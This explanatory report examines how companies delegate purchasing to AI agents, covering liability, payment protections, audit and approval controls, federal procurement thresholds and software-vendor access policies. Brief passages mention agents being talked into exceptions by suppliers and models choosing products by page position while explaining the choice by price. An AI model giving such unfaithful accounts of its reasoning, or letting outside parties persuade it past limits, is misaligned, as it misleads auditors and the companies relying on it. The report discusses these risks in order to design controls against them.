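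### Insurance and proof of authority

Ordinary business liability insurance is unlikely to help the factory either. It mainly pays when outsiders claim for injury or damaged property, and the factory's loss comes from buying too much. Insurers have also begun to narrow this cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Some insurers sell separate cover for AI that performs worse than its maker promised, as the German insurer Munich Re has since 2018, but many software contracts avoid making such promises.

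Payment companies have gone further, at least for card purchases. In April 2026 American Express announced that it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error. The customer must have authorized the agent, and the agent must be registered with American Express and have sent it the customer's authenticated instructions. The technical rules for registering agents were still being developed at the time, according to American Express's *The next generation of commerce*.

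Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, a consumer finance article from November 2026, names American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases. It reports that banks otherwise treat an agent's purchase as authorized by the customer, much as if the customer had lent someone the card.

Mastercard is working on evidence rather than compensation. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes Verifiable Intent, a system Mastercard developed with Google. It creates a tamper-resistant record of who authorized an agent, what they told it to buy and what the agent and the seller did. Buyers, sellers and card issuers can consult the record in a dispute, and each sees only the details it needs. Mastercard has published the specification for others to use. Kaushik, chief technology officer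 of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, also lists portable evidence of the user's intent among the benefits of a common standard.

Such a record would help the factory if its manager had authorized "up to 1,000 bearings" and the agent bought 10,000. It might even strengthen the factory's legal case, since a supplier who could see the limit would find it hard to deny knowing about the mistake. It would not help if the manager had told the agent to "keep us in bearings" and the agent had worked out the quantity from inaccurate stock data, because the record would show that the agent had acted within its instructions.

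These schemes work best for small card purchases. Companies usually pay for larger orders by invoice, which card protection does not cover. American Express has also promised its protection only to "eligible" customers.

### Does liability slow delegation?

One argument is that companies hold back because they don't know who will be liable. The UN General Assembly's resolution on the Model Law says uncertainty about the legal effect of automated contracting may hinder digital trade. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question "wide open", although it is about harm to consumers.

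The opposing argument is that the law is clear enough but companies dislike what it says. Proskauer describes the legal basis for electronic transactions as well established. The factory can be fairly sure that the order binds it, and the main uncertainty is whether it can get some of its money back. A cautious manager can assume that it can't and decide whether delegation is still worthwhile, so clearer rules would change the decision only if they moved some of the loss to someone else.

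American history gives the first argument little support. The federal E-SIGN Act, which made electronic signatures and contracts valid nationwide, took effect in October 2000, and states adopted UETA unusually fast. The Uniform Commercial Code, the main American law on sales, took nearly ten years to gain similar acceptance, according to ACC, an association of company lawyers. If legal doubt had been the main obstacle, electronic ordering should have sped up soon after E-SIGN took effect, but its share of manufacturers' shipments barely rose between 2000 and 2002.

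This is a rough test because manufacturing was in a downturn and most of that trade used EDI, which had its own contracts. The new laws should have mattered more for wholesalers' electronic sales outside EDI, but these were still a tiny share of their total sales in 2004. Growth might have been even slower without the new laws, and there is no way to tell from national figures.

EDI had spread before these laws existed. Trading partners signed agreements about which messages counted as orders and when a message took effect, and the American Bar Association published a model agreement in 1990. Unclear law evidently did not stop companies from using EDI when they traded often enough to make such an agreement worthwhile.

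The European Law Institute's draft clauses could do the same job for AI agents, but probably only with regular suppliers. An agent can email a supplier the factory has never dealt with, but this advantage shrinks if the two companies must first negotiate who pays for mistakes. For a €300 order, the negotiation could easily cost more than the risk it removes.

There is some evidence that companies delegate more readily when they don't carry the whole loss. For example, some customers who let suppliers manage their stock pay only for what they use or sell. This doesn't prove that limited liability was why they delegated, because the suppliers also had better information about production and delivery.

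Surveys don't settle the matter. In BCG's study, more respondents cited distrust of an agent's decisions or security risks than accountability for what it does. A manager who worries about accountability might find the law unclear, or might know who will be blamed.

The American Express scheme could provide a better test if customers let agents spend more on protected cards than on others, but it is too early to tell. Fortune (2026) described the use of agents for purchases as still relatively limited when the company announced the scheme. The historical record suggests that the buyer's exposure to loss limits delegation to agents more than legal uncertainty does, at least for orders from regular suppliers. Legal uncertainty probably matters more when agents on both sides agree on unusual terms without an existing contract, since *Quoine* gives judges only partial guidance there.

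## Audit rules and approval limits

A company that has to absorb its agent's mistakes has good reason to limit what the agent can order. Most companies already limit how much money each employee can commit, split the work of a purchase among several people, and have accounts staff check invoices before paying them. How far an agent can act alone depends largely on how managers apply these rules to it, and on whether auditors accept the result.

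### The checks on an ordinary purchase

Approval limits usually rise with rank. Suppose the pump factory lets the maintenance engineer commit €1,000, the production manager €10,000 and the plant director €50,000, and sends anything larger to the finance director. The production manager can then approve both the two pumps, at €3,680, and the usual order of 1,000 bearings, at €8,000. The mistaken order for 10,000 bearings would have gone to the finance director, who might well have asked why the factory needed so many.

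Separation of duties is the rule that no one person or system may request, approve, receive and pay for the same purchase. An employee who could do all four could invent a supplier, order pumps from it, confirm their arrival and send the money to a private bank account. If different people do these jobs, at least two of them would have to cooperate to commit this fraud.

The three-way match of order, receipt and invoice catches a supplier that delivers two pumps and bills for three, but it doesn't catch a bad purchasing decision. Only the approval examines whether the purchase makes sense. Letting an agent buy without approval up to a set limit therefore removes the main check on the decision itself for orders below that limit, while the other controls can continue much as before.

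An agent with accounts for ordering, confirming receipt and releasing payment would break separation of duties even if it never misbehaved, because anyone who tricked it could commit the whole fraud through it. Using a different agent for each step helps less if one employee writes all their instructions, or if they run on the same model and fall for the same trick. A shared model may be why the manager agent in Anthropic's shop was so lenient. Buying physical goods is somewhat safer because someone in the warehouse still has to count the pumps. When the factory buys consulting or software, there is nothing to count, so someone who used it should confirm that it was delivered.

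### What American law requires of listed companies

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires companies listed in the United States to report on whether controls like these work. It covers internal control over financial reporting, which the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) describes as the controls that give reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements are reliable and follow accounting rules. Management has to assess the controls every year, and the company's auditor has to attest to that assessment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2012). The smallest listed companies are exempt from the auditor's part.

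Auditors of listed companies assess internal control under *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its definition of internal control includes reasonable assurance that the company spends money "only in accordance with authorizations of management and directors". The definition doesn't require a person to approve each purchase. If the directors adopt a policy that lets an agent order up to $1,000 from approved suppliers, an order within that policy arguably has their authorization. Companies have long treated replenishment software this way.

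The rules also concern whether the accounts are accurate rather than whether the purchases were sensible. If the factory orders 10,000 bearings by mistake, its accounts are still correct as long as it records the 10,000 bearings and the €80,000 bill, and later writes the surplus down to what it can sell for. An auditor would worry more about an agent that recorded purchases in the wrong year or paid a supplier that didn't exist.

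The finding that companies most want to avoid is a material weakness, a reasonable possibility that their controls will fail to prevent or catch a material error in the accounts in time. A single material weakness requires the auditor to give an adverse opinion, even if no error has happened. The auditor has to test a control directly and can't conclude that it works because the accounts turned out to be right, so a manager can't settle the matter by saying that the agent made no mistakes all year.

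Fewer companies may soon need an auditor to attest to their internal controls. In May 2026, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed limiting this requirement to companies in its top size category. The proposal would also raise the threshold for that category from $700 million to $2 billion of public float, the value of shares held by outside investors, according to Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*. *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*, by the law firm Hunton, cites the SEC's estimate that 19.2% of about 6,000 companies, with 93.5% of the total float, would remain in the category. *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*, by the accounting firm Weaver, notes that every company would still have to assess its own controls.

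If the SEC adopts the proposal, medium-sized listed companies could introduce buying agents without an outside opinion on their controls. That probably wouldn't much change how much purchasing agents handle overall, because the largest companies would still need an opinion and presumably do most of the buying. Smaller companies have also been slower to scale agents in McKinsey's surveys, and many of them never needed an opinion.

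### Public money and named officials

Public buyers face a stricter rule about who decides. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most purchasing by US federal agencies, defines a contracting officer as a person with authority to enter into contracts, and normally only that officer can commit the government. A written appointment, often called a warrant, states the limits of that authority. Agencies can also authorize other employees to make small purchases, usually with a government payment card. An AI agent may search for suppliers and prepare the order, but an official has to make the award, so "act after approval" is about as far as delegation can go under these rules.

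Since 1 October 2025, officials have generally been able to make purchases of up to $15,000, known as micro-purchases, without asking for competing quotes, according to Centre Law Group's *Inflation Updates to FAR Thresholds*. For some emergencies and military operations, the limit is $25,000 inside the United States and $40,000 outside it. It is lower for construction and services under certain wage laws. Purchases above the micro-purchase limit and up to $350,000 generally qualify for simplified procedures.

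The government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* lists every change since the 1990s. These are the changes to the general thresholds.

| Effective | Micro-purchase threshold | Simplified procedures up to |
|---|---|---|
| December 1994 | $2,500 | |
| July 1995 | | $100,000 |
| September 2006 | $3,000 | |
| October 2010 | | $150,000 |
| October 2015 | $3,500 | |
| August 2020 | $10,000 | $250,000 |
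| October 2025 | $15,000 | $350,000 |

The micro-purchase threshold has grown sixfold in 31 years, or about 6% a year, while consumer prices have a little more than doubled, so the government has become more relaxed about small purchases. Most of this change came in a single step in 2020, after 25 years in which the threshold barely moved. A company can change an agent's limit in its software in a few minutes, so the federal record is weak evidence of how fast companies will move. It is a better guide to public bodies, where changing a delegation may require a new regulation.

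The regulation is being rewritten. *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that the first proposed rules came out in June 2026. A second round covers 16 parts, including Part 13 on simplified purchases, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. A higher threshold would let officials buy more without quotes, but letting software make the award would require changing the rule on who can commit the government.

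An agent may have the most influence over small purchases, because a cardholder who doesn't need to compare quotes may accept the one supplier the agent proposes.

### What an auditor needs from an agent

The most detailed guidance on AI in internal control is COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). COSO is a private organization sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives, and many companies use its general framework to assess their controls. The new guidance isn't law, but auditors and managers who already use the framework will probably consult it.

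An agent first needs its own account in the ERP system. If it uses a buyer's password, the records will attribute its orders to the buyer, and an auditor can't tell which decisions the buyer made. The paint company's data distinguishes people from software only because the company gave its software 20 separate accounts. COSO also recommends that each AI tool have a named human owner who has the authority to change it and is responsible for the results.

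The ERP system should enforce limits on what the agent's account can do. Suppose the factory's agent may order up to €5,000. If that limit appears only in the agent's written instructions, the model may misread it or a supplier may persuade it to make an exception. If the ERP system rejects anything larger, the auditor can test the limit by trying an order for €5,001. The factory should also stop whoever configures the agent from approving its orders, since that employee could raise the limit and then approve a larger order.

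COSO gives the example of an agent that matches accounting records and posts the result by itself only if its confidence is above a tested threshold and the case breaks no policy. It sends everything else to a person. More than one person must approve any change to the threshold, and a sample of the results is checked afterward. A buying agent could work the same way, using price, supplier and quantity to determine which orders to send to a human buyer.

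The auditor also needs a record of what the agent did and why. For important processes, COSO recommends keeping the prompts, outputs, model version and settings. For a pump order, that would include all the quotes the agent saw, not just the winning one. A written explanation from the agent is useful but weaker evidence, because a model that picked a product for its position on the page, as models did in the mock shop, might well explain the choice by price or ratings. An auditor who has the original quotes can shuffle them and run the choice again to see whether their order affected it.

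The PCAOB standard ranks four kinds of test by the strength of their evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents and re-performing the control. For ordinary software, auditors who have tested an automated control once may conclude in later years, without repeating the test, that it still works if they can verify that nobody has changed it and the company's general controls over its computer systems are sound.

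A language model makes that shortcut hard to use. Its provider may replace it without the customer noticing, and even an unchanged model may pick different suppliers when given the same quotes twice. The inputs can also change. In one of COSO's examples, a tool that reads discount terms in supplier contracts records "no discount" because a new template uses unfamiliar wording.

Under the PCAOB standard, auditors check that a person who performs a control has the necessary authority and competence, and they generally treat automated controls as lower risk. An agent fits neither category, because it is automated but its answers can vary as a person's do. The limits around it, such as the €5,000 cap, can remain ordinary automated controls, but auditors will probably have to test its judgements by sampling, as they would test an employee's.

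Testing an AI agent takes more cases than testing a fixed rule. If an agent makes an error in 1% of cases, the chance that it gets all of n independent cases right is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A company that wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is under 1% therefore needs 299 test purchases without a mistake. For an error rate under 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. It should repeat the tests after each new model version.

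An agent can complete 299 practice purchases overnight for a small sum. It would be impractical to ask a human buyer to do this every time they change jobs. Preparing realistic cases with known right answers costs more, but the company has to do most of that work only once.

Full logs can also make an agent easier to audit than people. A manager's approval often leaves only a name and a time, and auditors usually check a sample of approvals. If 8 of 800 orders are wrong, a random sample of 40 has about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. With complete records, a program can check all 800 for prices above the contract, unapproved suppliers or unusual quantities. It will miss errors that the records do not reveal, such as a pump with the wrong specification. COSO suggests using several AI models to check one another, but warns that monitoring systems also need monitoring.

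When an AI agent runs on a software company's servers, the customer's auditor also has to consider that company's controls, typically by reading a report from the company's own auditor. If the report covers the period to September and the software company replaces the model in October, the customer's auditor has to ask about the change and may need to do more tests before signing off on the December accounts.

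The PCAOB has yet to settle how auditors should treat AI purchasing agents. Auditing tools that use AI still fall largely under older standards, according to the California accountants' society CalCPA. In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025), Christina Ho, then a board member, calls for clear guidance on validating models and documenting their use. The board has since asked the public what its priorities should be, and dozens of replies put AI near the top, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

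Much of this debate is about auditors' own use of AI, so rules for their clients' buying agents may take longer. COSO suggests that companies may need to redefine "control failure", replacing a single pass-or-fail test with acceptable ranges for accuracy, security and other qualities. The existing standard already partly allows this, since a control doesn't have to work every time to count as effective.

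### What a higher limit changes

Suppose a company places 1,000 orders a year, worth $10 million in total. Of these, 800 are under $1,000 and total $300,000. An agent with a limit of $1,000 per order would handle 80% of the orders but only 3% of the spending.

To see what raising the limit does, suppose the other 200 orders are 100 between $1,000 and $5,000 (worth $250,000 in total), 60 between $5,000 and $25,000 ($750,000), 25 between $25,000 and $100,000 ($1.25 million) and 15 above $100,000 ($7.45 million). All these numbers are illustrative.

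| Agent's limit | Share of orders | Share of spending | Orders left to people | Share of the agent's spending that would have to be misrecorded to reach $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 80% | 3% | 200 | 33% |
| $5,000 | 90% | 5.5% | 100 | 18% |
| $25,000 | 96% | 13% | 40 | 8% |
| $100,000 | 98.5% | 25.5% | 15 | 4% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1% |

The last column shows what share of the agent's purchases would have to be wrong in the accounts before the total error became material. If purchases make up half the company's turnover and its pre-tax profit is 10% of turnover, that profit is $2 million. Auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit when they decide how large an error is material, which is $100,000 here. With a $1,000 limit, a third of everything the agent bought would have to be wrong. With a $100,000 limit, 4% would be enough. The same arithmetic holds for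 a company a thousand times larger if the proportions are the same. Audit rules are therefore a weak obstacle to agents that place small orders, but a stronger one as the limit rises.

Most of the savings from delegating approvals come from small orders, though much of the spending is on larger ones. At the earlier estimate of $3.33 per approval, a $1,000 limit saves $2,667 a year. Raising it to $5,000 saves another $333, and removing it would save only about $50 more than a $100,000 limit does. Large orders take longer to approve than this estimate assumes, but they are also where an approver's time is most useful. A company that wants agents mainly to cut paperwork therefore has little reason to let them approve larger orders.

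Better agents justify a higher approval limit, but this only modestly increases the share of spending that needs no approval. By the earlier calculation, if the approver catches 60% of errors, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the order size above which approval is worthwhile from about $1,100 to about $11,000. In this example, the share of orders below the limit would rise from 80% to between 90% and 96%, and their share of spending from 3% to between 5.5% and 13%.

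Real distributions of order size are hard to find, because companies rarely publish them. The paint company's data offer a rough check, because the mean order line is 7.61 times the median. If the sizes follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, this ratio determines how the money is spread over the lines. The standard deviation of the logarithms is

σ = √(2 ln(mean / median)) = √(2 ln 7.61) ≈ 2.01

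A limit of k times the median then covers a share Φ(ln k / σ) of the lines and Φ(ln k / σ - σ) of the money, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Limit, as a multiple of the median line | Share of lines | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 5% |
| 10 | 87% | 19% |
| 50 | 97% | 47% |
| 200 | 99.6% | 73% |

The paint company's spending is much less concentrated than the invented company's. An agent that handled 97% of the paint company's order lines would handle nearly half of its spending, while one that handled 96% of the invented company's orders would handle 13%. The paint company estimate is probably too high, because one order can contain many lines and a lognormal curve may miss a few very large contracts. But the difference is large enough that converting an order share into a spend share requires the company's own records.

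A limit on each order is not enough by itself, because an agent with a €10,000 limit could still buy 10,000 bearings in ten orders of €8,000. Federal rules forbid officials to split a purchase to stay below a threshold, and a company can build a similar rule into its software by capping the agent's spending per day and per supplier. Few large companies seem to have gone this far, since only 18% of those in the Gartner survey that Gibson describes had fully defined when AI may act alone.

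### Approvals that become a formality

Economists had a theory of this problem before companies had AI agents. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over the decision (real authority). In their model, a boss and a subordinate each put effort into learning which project is best. The boss learns it with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A boss who knows the answer chooses. One who doesn't accepts the subordinate's proposal, provided that the two have similar enough interests. The subordinate therefore makes the choice with probability

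(1 - E) × e

even though the boss keeps the right to overrule. If a manager properly examines 5% of an agent's orders and the agent nearly always has a proposal, the agent effectively decides about 95% of them. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both increase a subordinate's real authority, and an agent that sends a manager two hundred orders a day creates plenty of both.

"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) argues for giving up formal authority mainly because a subordinate who expects the boss to interfere has less reason to look for good projects. That argument mostly fails for software, since a buying agent reads every quote it receives whether or not a manager may reject its choice. A company can keep the right to overrule an agent without discouraging it. Formal approval may therefore last longer with agents than it would with human buyers,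 even as real authority, meaning effective control over decisions, moves to the agents. Surveys that ask who approves purchases would then understate how much companies have delegated.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a company that can give a decision to an AI, whose choices match the company's interests better, or to a person, who has to make an effort to learn what each option is worth. The person tries less hard if the AI is likely to decide. A company that needs the person's effort is therefore more likely to leave the decision with them, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable.

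In purchasing, the valuable effort might be a buyer's visit to a pump maker that seems to be in financial trouble. Such a visit matters for a large contract, but hardly at all for a $300 order that no buyer would have studied. The theory fits the pattern at Walmart and similar companies, which started with small suppliers. But it is a model, and it leaves out some things that real approvers care about, such as who gets the blame.

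More reliable agents could also make approvers less careful. Someone who reviews 40 orders a day will encounter a mistake about every two and a half days if the agent errs on 1% of them, but only once every five working weeks if it errs on 0.1%. It is hard to keep looking for mistakes that rare. COSO lists automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, among the risks.

A manager's signature alone does not satisfy auditors either. COSO counts a company as relying on AI if a manager approves entries after looking only at the AI's output, and expects the company to keep evidence about the AI itself, such as the model version and the reasons for choosing a sample. If the manager repeats the work on all the items or a sample, less evidence may be enough. A company that gives its managers no time to check would therefore pay them to approve entries and still have to test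 the agent.

Managers can test whether approvals work by adding deliberately wrong orders to the queue, much as airport security staff are shown false images of weapons on their X-ray screens. If an approver catches 24 of 40, the catch rate is about 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be between 45% and 75%. A low rate might improve if the approver had fewer orders to read. If it stays close to zero, the agent is in practice already acting on its own within limits, and the company could replace the approvals with spending caps and a few careful random checks without losing much protection.

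## Dependence on software vendors

A company that has settled its approval limits may be unable to use the buying agent it prefers, because the agent has to work inside software that another company controls. Vendor lock-in, a dependence on a software supplier that makes it costly to switch or to connect rival products, can speed up delegation because a vendor can deliver an agent to thousands of customers in one update. It can also slow delegation if the vendor keeps better agents out.

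### What it costs to change systems

A company gains from changing its purchasing system only if the yearly gain, over the years it counts, exceeds the one-off cost of the change:

g × T > D + R + n × s

Here g is the yearly gain, T the number of years, D the cost of moving the data, R the cost of retraining staff, n the number of suppliers and s the cost of reconnecting each one.

Suppose a new system with a good buying agent would save the pump factory €40,000 a year after fees. Switching would cost €150,000: €60,000 to move the data, €30,000 to retrain 25 people, and €60,000 to reconnect 120 suppliers at €500 each. A finance director who counts three years of savings (€120,000) will stay with the old system, and one who counts five (€200,000) will switch.

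Switching becomes much less attractive if the existing vendor adds its own agent. If that agent saves €25,000 a year and the factory doesn't have to move anything, the rival system is only €15,000 a year better, and switching takes ten years to pay off. The existing vendor can therefore keep the customer with a less effective agent.

Switching costs are high enough to delay moves even between two products of the same vendor. SAP wants users of ECC, its older ERP system, to move to the newer S/4HANA. DSAG (2026), the association of German-speaking SAP users, surveyed 198 member organizations in December 2025 and January 2026 and found that 54% still used ECC or its predecessors. Among those still planning to invest in ECC, 37% intended to move by the end of 2027. Almost half were aiming for the end of 2030, although the delay means paying extra for maintenance.

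### Where the dependence comes from

The first dependence is on the ERP system. An agent that only advises can often work from emailed quotations and an exported price list, but one that places orders has to read the current records and write new ones. The ERP vendor's terms therefore matter more as the delegation level rises.

Supplier networks, the services through which a buyer's suppliers receive orders and send invoices, also make it harder to change vendors. Some operators charge suppliers for access. If the factory leaves, its 120 suppliers have to set themselves up on another network, and those that already pay for one may not want a second.

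Companies that used EDI depended on value-added networks to carry their messages, but they could switch networks without changing the messages' content because the messages followed public standards. Walmart began moving its suppliers to EDI over the internet in 2002, using an open standard called AS2. Leaving an ERP system is harder because the vendor designed the structure of the records.

Vendors have charged for access to those records before. In 2017 an English judge ruled for SAP against the drinks company Diageo, whose Salesforce software had used SAP data without the right licences. Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* (2026) puts the sum involved at more than £54 million. SAP also pursued the brewer AB InBev for a reported $600 million before the two settled. In 2018 SAP introduced a pricing model for certain documents that outside software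 creates in its systems.

### What vendors now allow outside agents to do

Most vendors' terms refer to two connection standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). With MCP, an agent requests a list of a system's tools, such as "create purchase order", with the fields to fill in, and calls the one it needs. With A2A, it hands a task to another agent. To buy two pumps through MCP, the factory's agent would submit the part number and quantity itself. Through A2A, it would ask the vendor's agent for two pumps, and that agent would work out the steps.

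SAP has the strictest terms of the large vendors. In April 2026 it published a policy on its application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other programs request data or actions. In slides explaining the policy, SAP (2026) says that autonomous AI agents may use these APIs "only via an endorsed SAP architecture". Customers can choose any outside AI platform that connects through an approved route, such as an A2A connection to Joule, SAP's own family of agents, or a gateway that offers selected functions through MCP.

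Techzine objects that the A2A route uses two AI models to do the work of one, which raises cost and delay, and that the results are less predictable because Joule interprets each request. The MCP gateway avoids these problems but charges for each call and, according to Techzine, lacks the business context that SAP presents as its main advantage. Philipp Herzig, SAP's chief technology officer, disagrees. He told Tredger (2026), in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*, that SAP's agent gateway gives "full interoperability", though he also said that tailoring an AI use case inevitably brings some lock-in.

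SAP attributes the policy to a surge in automated traffic. ASUG, an association of SAP customers in the Americas, explains that agents without enough context often work by trial and error, which multiplies their calls, and that SAP had to slow some customers' access. The traffic is a real problem, but limits on the number of calls would deal with much of it. The user group DSAG argues in *New SAP API Policy* (2026) that the restrictions seem to go further than the technology requires, and complains that customers running pilots can't tell whether they will be allowed to put them into regular use.

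| Vendor | How outside agents connect | Charges and limits |
|---|---|---|
| SAP (ERP and purchasing) | A2A to Joule agents, or the MCP gateway | A2A free during 2026; charge per call at the gateway |
| Coupa (purchasing) | MCP, with more than 30 tools for procurement, invoices, contracts and expenses | Each user's existing permissions apply |
| Salesforce (sales and customer records) | APIs, preferably those made for agents | Agents must identify themselves and respect call limits |
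| ServiceNow (internal requests and workflows) | Its Action Fabric layer | Charge per action |
| Datadog (system monitoring) | MCP | 5,000 requests a day or 50,000 a month, with exceptions |

PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play* (2026) is the source for the ServiceNow and Datadog terms. It also reports that the chief executive of Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, sees considerable financial upside in charging for agent access. Vendors have long charged per employee, and an agent can make thousands of calls to the software a day without adding an employee.

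Coupa's terms are the second most important for purchasing, after SAP's, and are much more open. According to Coupa's *Drive smarter spend strategies with AI*, outside agents such as Microsoft's Copilot can read from and write to Coupa's system.

Salesforce is also open, but with more conditions. Its rules, last updated in June (Salesforce, 2026), forbid developers to disguise an agent's identity, including by passing requests through a chain of other agents, which an auditor would probably welcome. But under the *SFDC API License and Terms of Service*, Salesforce can end third-party access for any reason without compensating the customer. It has already tightened access to Slack, its workplace messaging service. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) describes new terms that ban bulk exports, lasting copies and any use of Slack data in large language models. If employees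 request and approve purchases in Slack, an outside agent can't learn from those conversations. Salesforce Ben's *Fivetran vs Salesforce Dispute* describes an ongoing dispute with Fivetran, which moves data between business systems, and reports that Salesforce has acknowledged changing the price of its connector programme.

SAP and Salesforce have since clashed over purchasing data. At a conference in autumn 2026, Salesforce demonstrated an agent that entered suppliers into an SAP system on its own. Salesforce argued that the agent had used the ordinary screens through service accounts and had never called the protected interfaces. Experts cited in the Slovenian magazine article *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (Monitor, 2026) disagreed on whether this obviously breached the spirit of SAP's policy or was a grey area. A company that relied on this method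 would run a legal risk, and its agent, like an RPA robot, would depend on screens that SAP can change.

### Agents that arrive with an update

Existing vendors have a great advantage in getting customers to start using agents, because they already have the contracts, the data and the user accounts. SAP has also made Joule Studio 2.0, its tool for building agents, free until the end of 2026. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) compares this to how Microsoft spread Teams, which was free at first and later hard to leave. Christoph Buerki, Novartis's head of procurement, says in an October press release from SAP (2026) that the drug company helped develop SAP's sourcing assistant and recently began a pilot. Coupa also plans to build agents into the platform its customers already use, according to Forrester's *Coupa’s Inspire 2026 Unveils A Strategy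 And Acquisition Spree* (2026).

Even so, SAP's customers had mostly started with other companies' AI products. In the DSAG survey, 43% of respondents, about 85 organizations, had implemented AI use cases. Of these, 77% had some in production with other companies' products, and only 3%, or two or three organizations, had some in production with SAP's. Thomas Saueressig, SAP's chief customer officer, told Techzine that the survey was unrepresentative because fewer than 100 organizations took part, and that 68% of SAP's Fortune 500 customers use its AI. Sampling error can't explain a gap of 77% to 3%, even in a sample this small, and the 68% includes features much older than Joule.

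The gap is weaker evidence about buying agents, though. Many of the outside products were probably general chatbots, which are easy to adopt because they don't need access to the ERP system. Jens Hungershausen, DSAG's chairman, drew a similar distinction between standard language-model products and AI that works within SAP. The survey also ended before SAP's free offer. There is little later evidence, but LeMagIT's *SAP et l'IA* (2026), from October, still describes French-speaking customers as slow to start AI projects inside their ERP systems, partly because they know little about what SAP offers.

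Many customers also can't receive a new agent by update. In the DSAG survey, 56% used S/4HANA on-premises, 17% in a private cloud and 5% in the public cloud. Hungershausen said companies with on-premises or heavily customized systems had so far been able to use SAP's AI only to a limited extent. If new agents come mainly to cloud customers, at most about a fifth of the surveyed organizations could get one without first changing their ERP system. The share is presumably higher among customers of vendors such as Coupa, which sell their software as a cloud service.

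### Pricing rivals out, and waiting

A vendor can keep customers from using a better outside agent by charging for access or capping it, without banning the agent. Suppose the factory keeps its ERP system and connects an outside agent that would save €15,000 a year more than the vendor's own. The agent handles 3,000 orders a year and makes 40 calls to the ERP system per order, or 120,000 calls a year. A charge of 12.5 cents per call would cancel that advantage. A cap can have the same effect. If the ERP vendor copied Datadog's limit of 50,000 requests a month, the agent could handle 1,250 orders a month, enough for this factory but not for a large retailer.

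Uncertainty about future charges may slow adoption more than the charges themselves. In May 2026 SAP had not published its 2027 prices for heavy use of the agent gateway, and Forrester advised companies to freeze new multiyear contracts for outside agents that depend on SAP data unless SAP gave them written guarantees. The purchasing managers who hesitated over e-procurement in 2001 similarly feared choosing the wrong technology.

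The length of the contract makes a large difference to whether waiting is sensible. If the factory signs a three-year contract at €20,000 a year and the new charges make the agent useless, it loses €60,000. If it waits a year and the charges turn out to be harmless, it has missed €15,000 of savings. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of ruinous charges, p, satisfies

p × 60,000 > (1 - p) × 15,000

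which means a chance above 20%. With a one-year contract the possible loss falls to €20,000, and waiting makes sense only above 43%. Sellers of outside agents could therefore overcome much of this hesitation with shorter contracts. Forrester itself recommended trying Joule Studio while it was free, as long as the customer put a ceiling on later prices into its SAP contract.

### Open standards

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers a year later. In December 2025 it handed the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software projects. SAP joined the Agentic AI Foundation within days (Fempel, 2026, *SAP at the Agentic AI Foundation*). The Linux Foundation also manages A2A, which Google launched in 2025, and SAP sits on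 A2A's technical steering committee.

Payment standards are newer and have rival sponsors. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and American Express. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol the same month. Both suit online checkouts better than paying suppliers by invoice.

Shared standards reduce the cost of connecting agents to business systems. Linking 10 agents to 10 systems could take 100 connections without a standard, but only 20 implementations if each agent and system supports the same one. Standards lower the cost of changing agents more than the cost of changing ERP systems, because a company can change agents without moving its records.

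However, a standard doesn't require a vendor to give outside agents access. SAP helps write the A2A standard and lists "no vendor lock-in" among its benefits, but still decides which agents may connect and what they pay. The networks that carried EDI messages also charged for access, even though the message formats were public. The number of MCP servers is therefore a poor measure of how freely agents can buy, since most of those servers have nothing to do with purchasing and a vendor can charge for access to any of them.

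Coupa is a better example of what open access makes possible. The drug company AstraZeneca, which spends over $20 billion a year, has combined Coupa's system with Pactum's negotiation software, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). As of May 2026, the combination had been in use for less than three weeks, so it shows that a large company can connect the two products but not yet that it benefits from doing so.

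### The EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, makes it easier to leave a cloud vendor. Customers can switch with no more than two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify the delay, and must let the customer take its data along. From 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for the switch, though they can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

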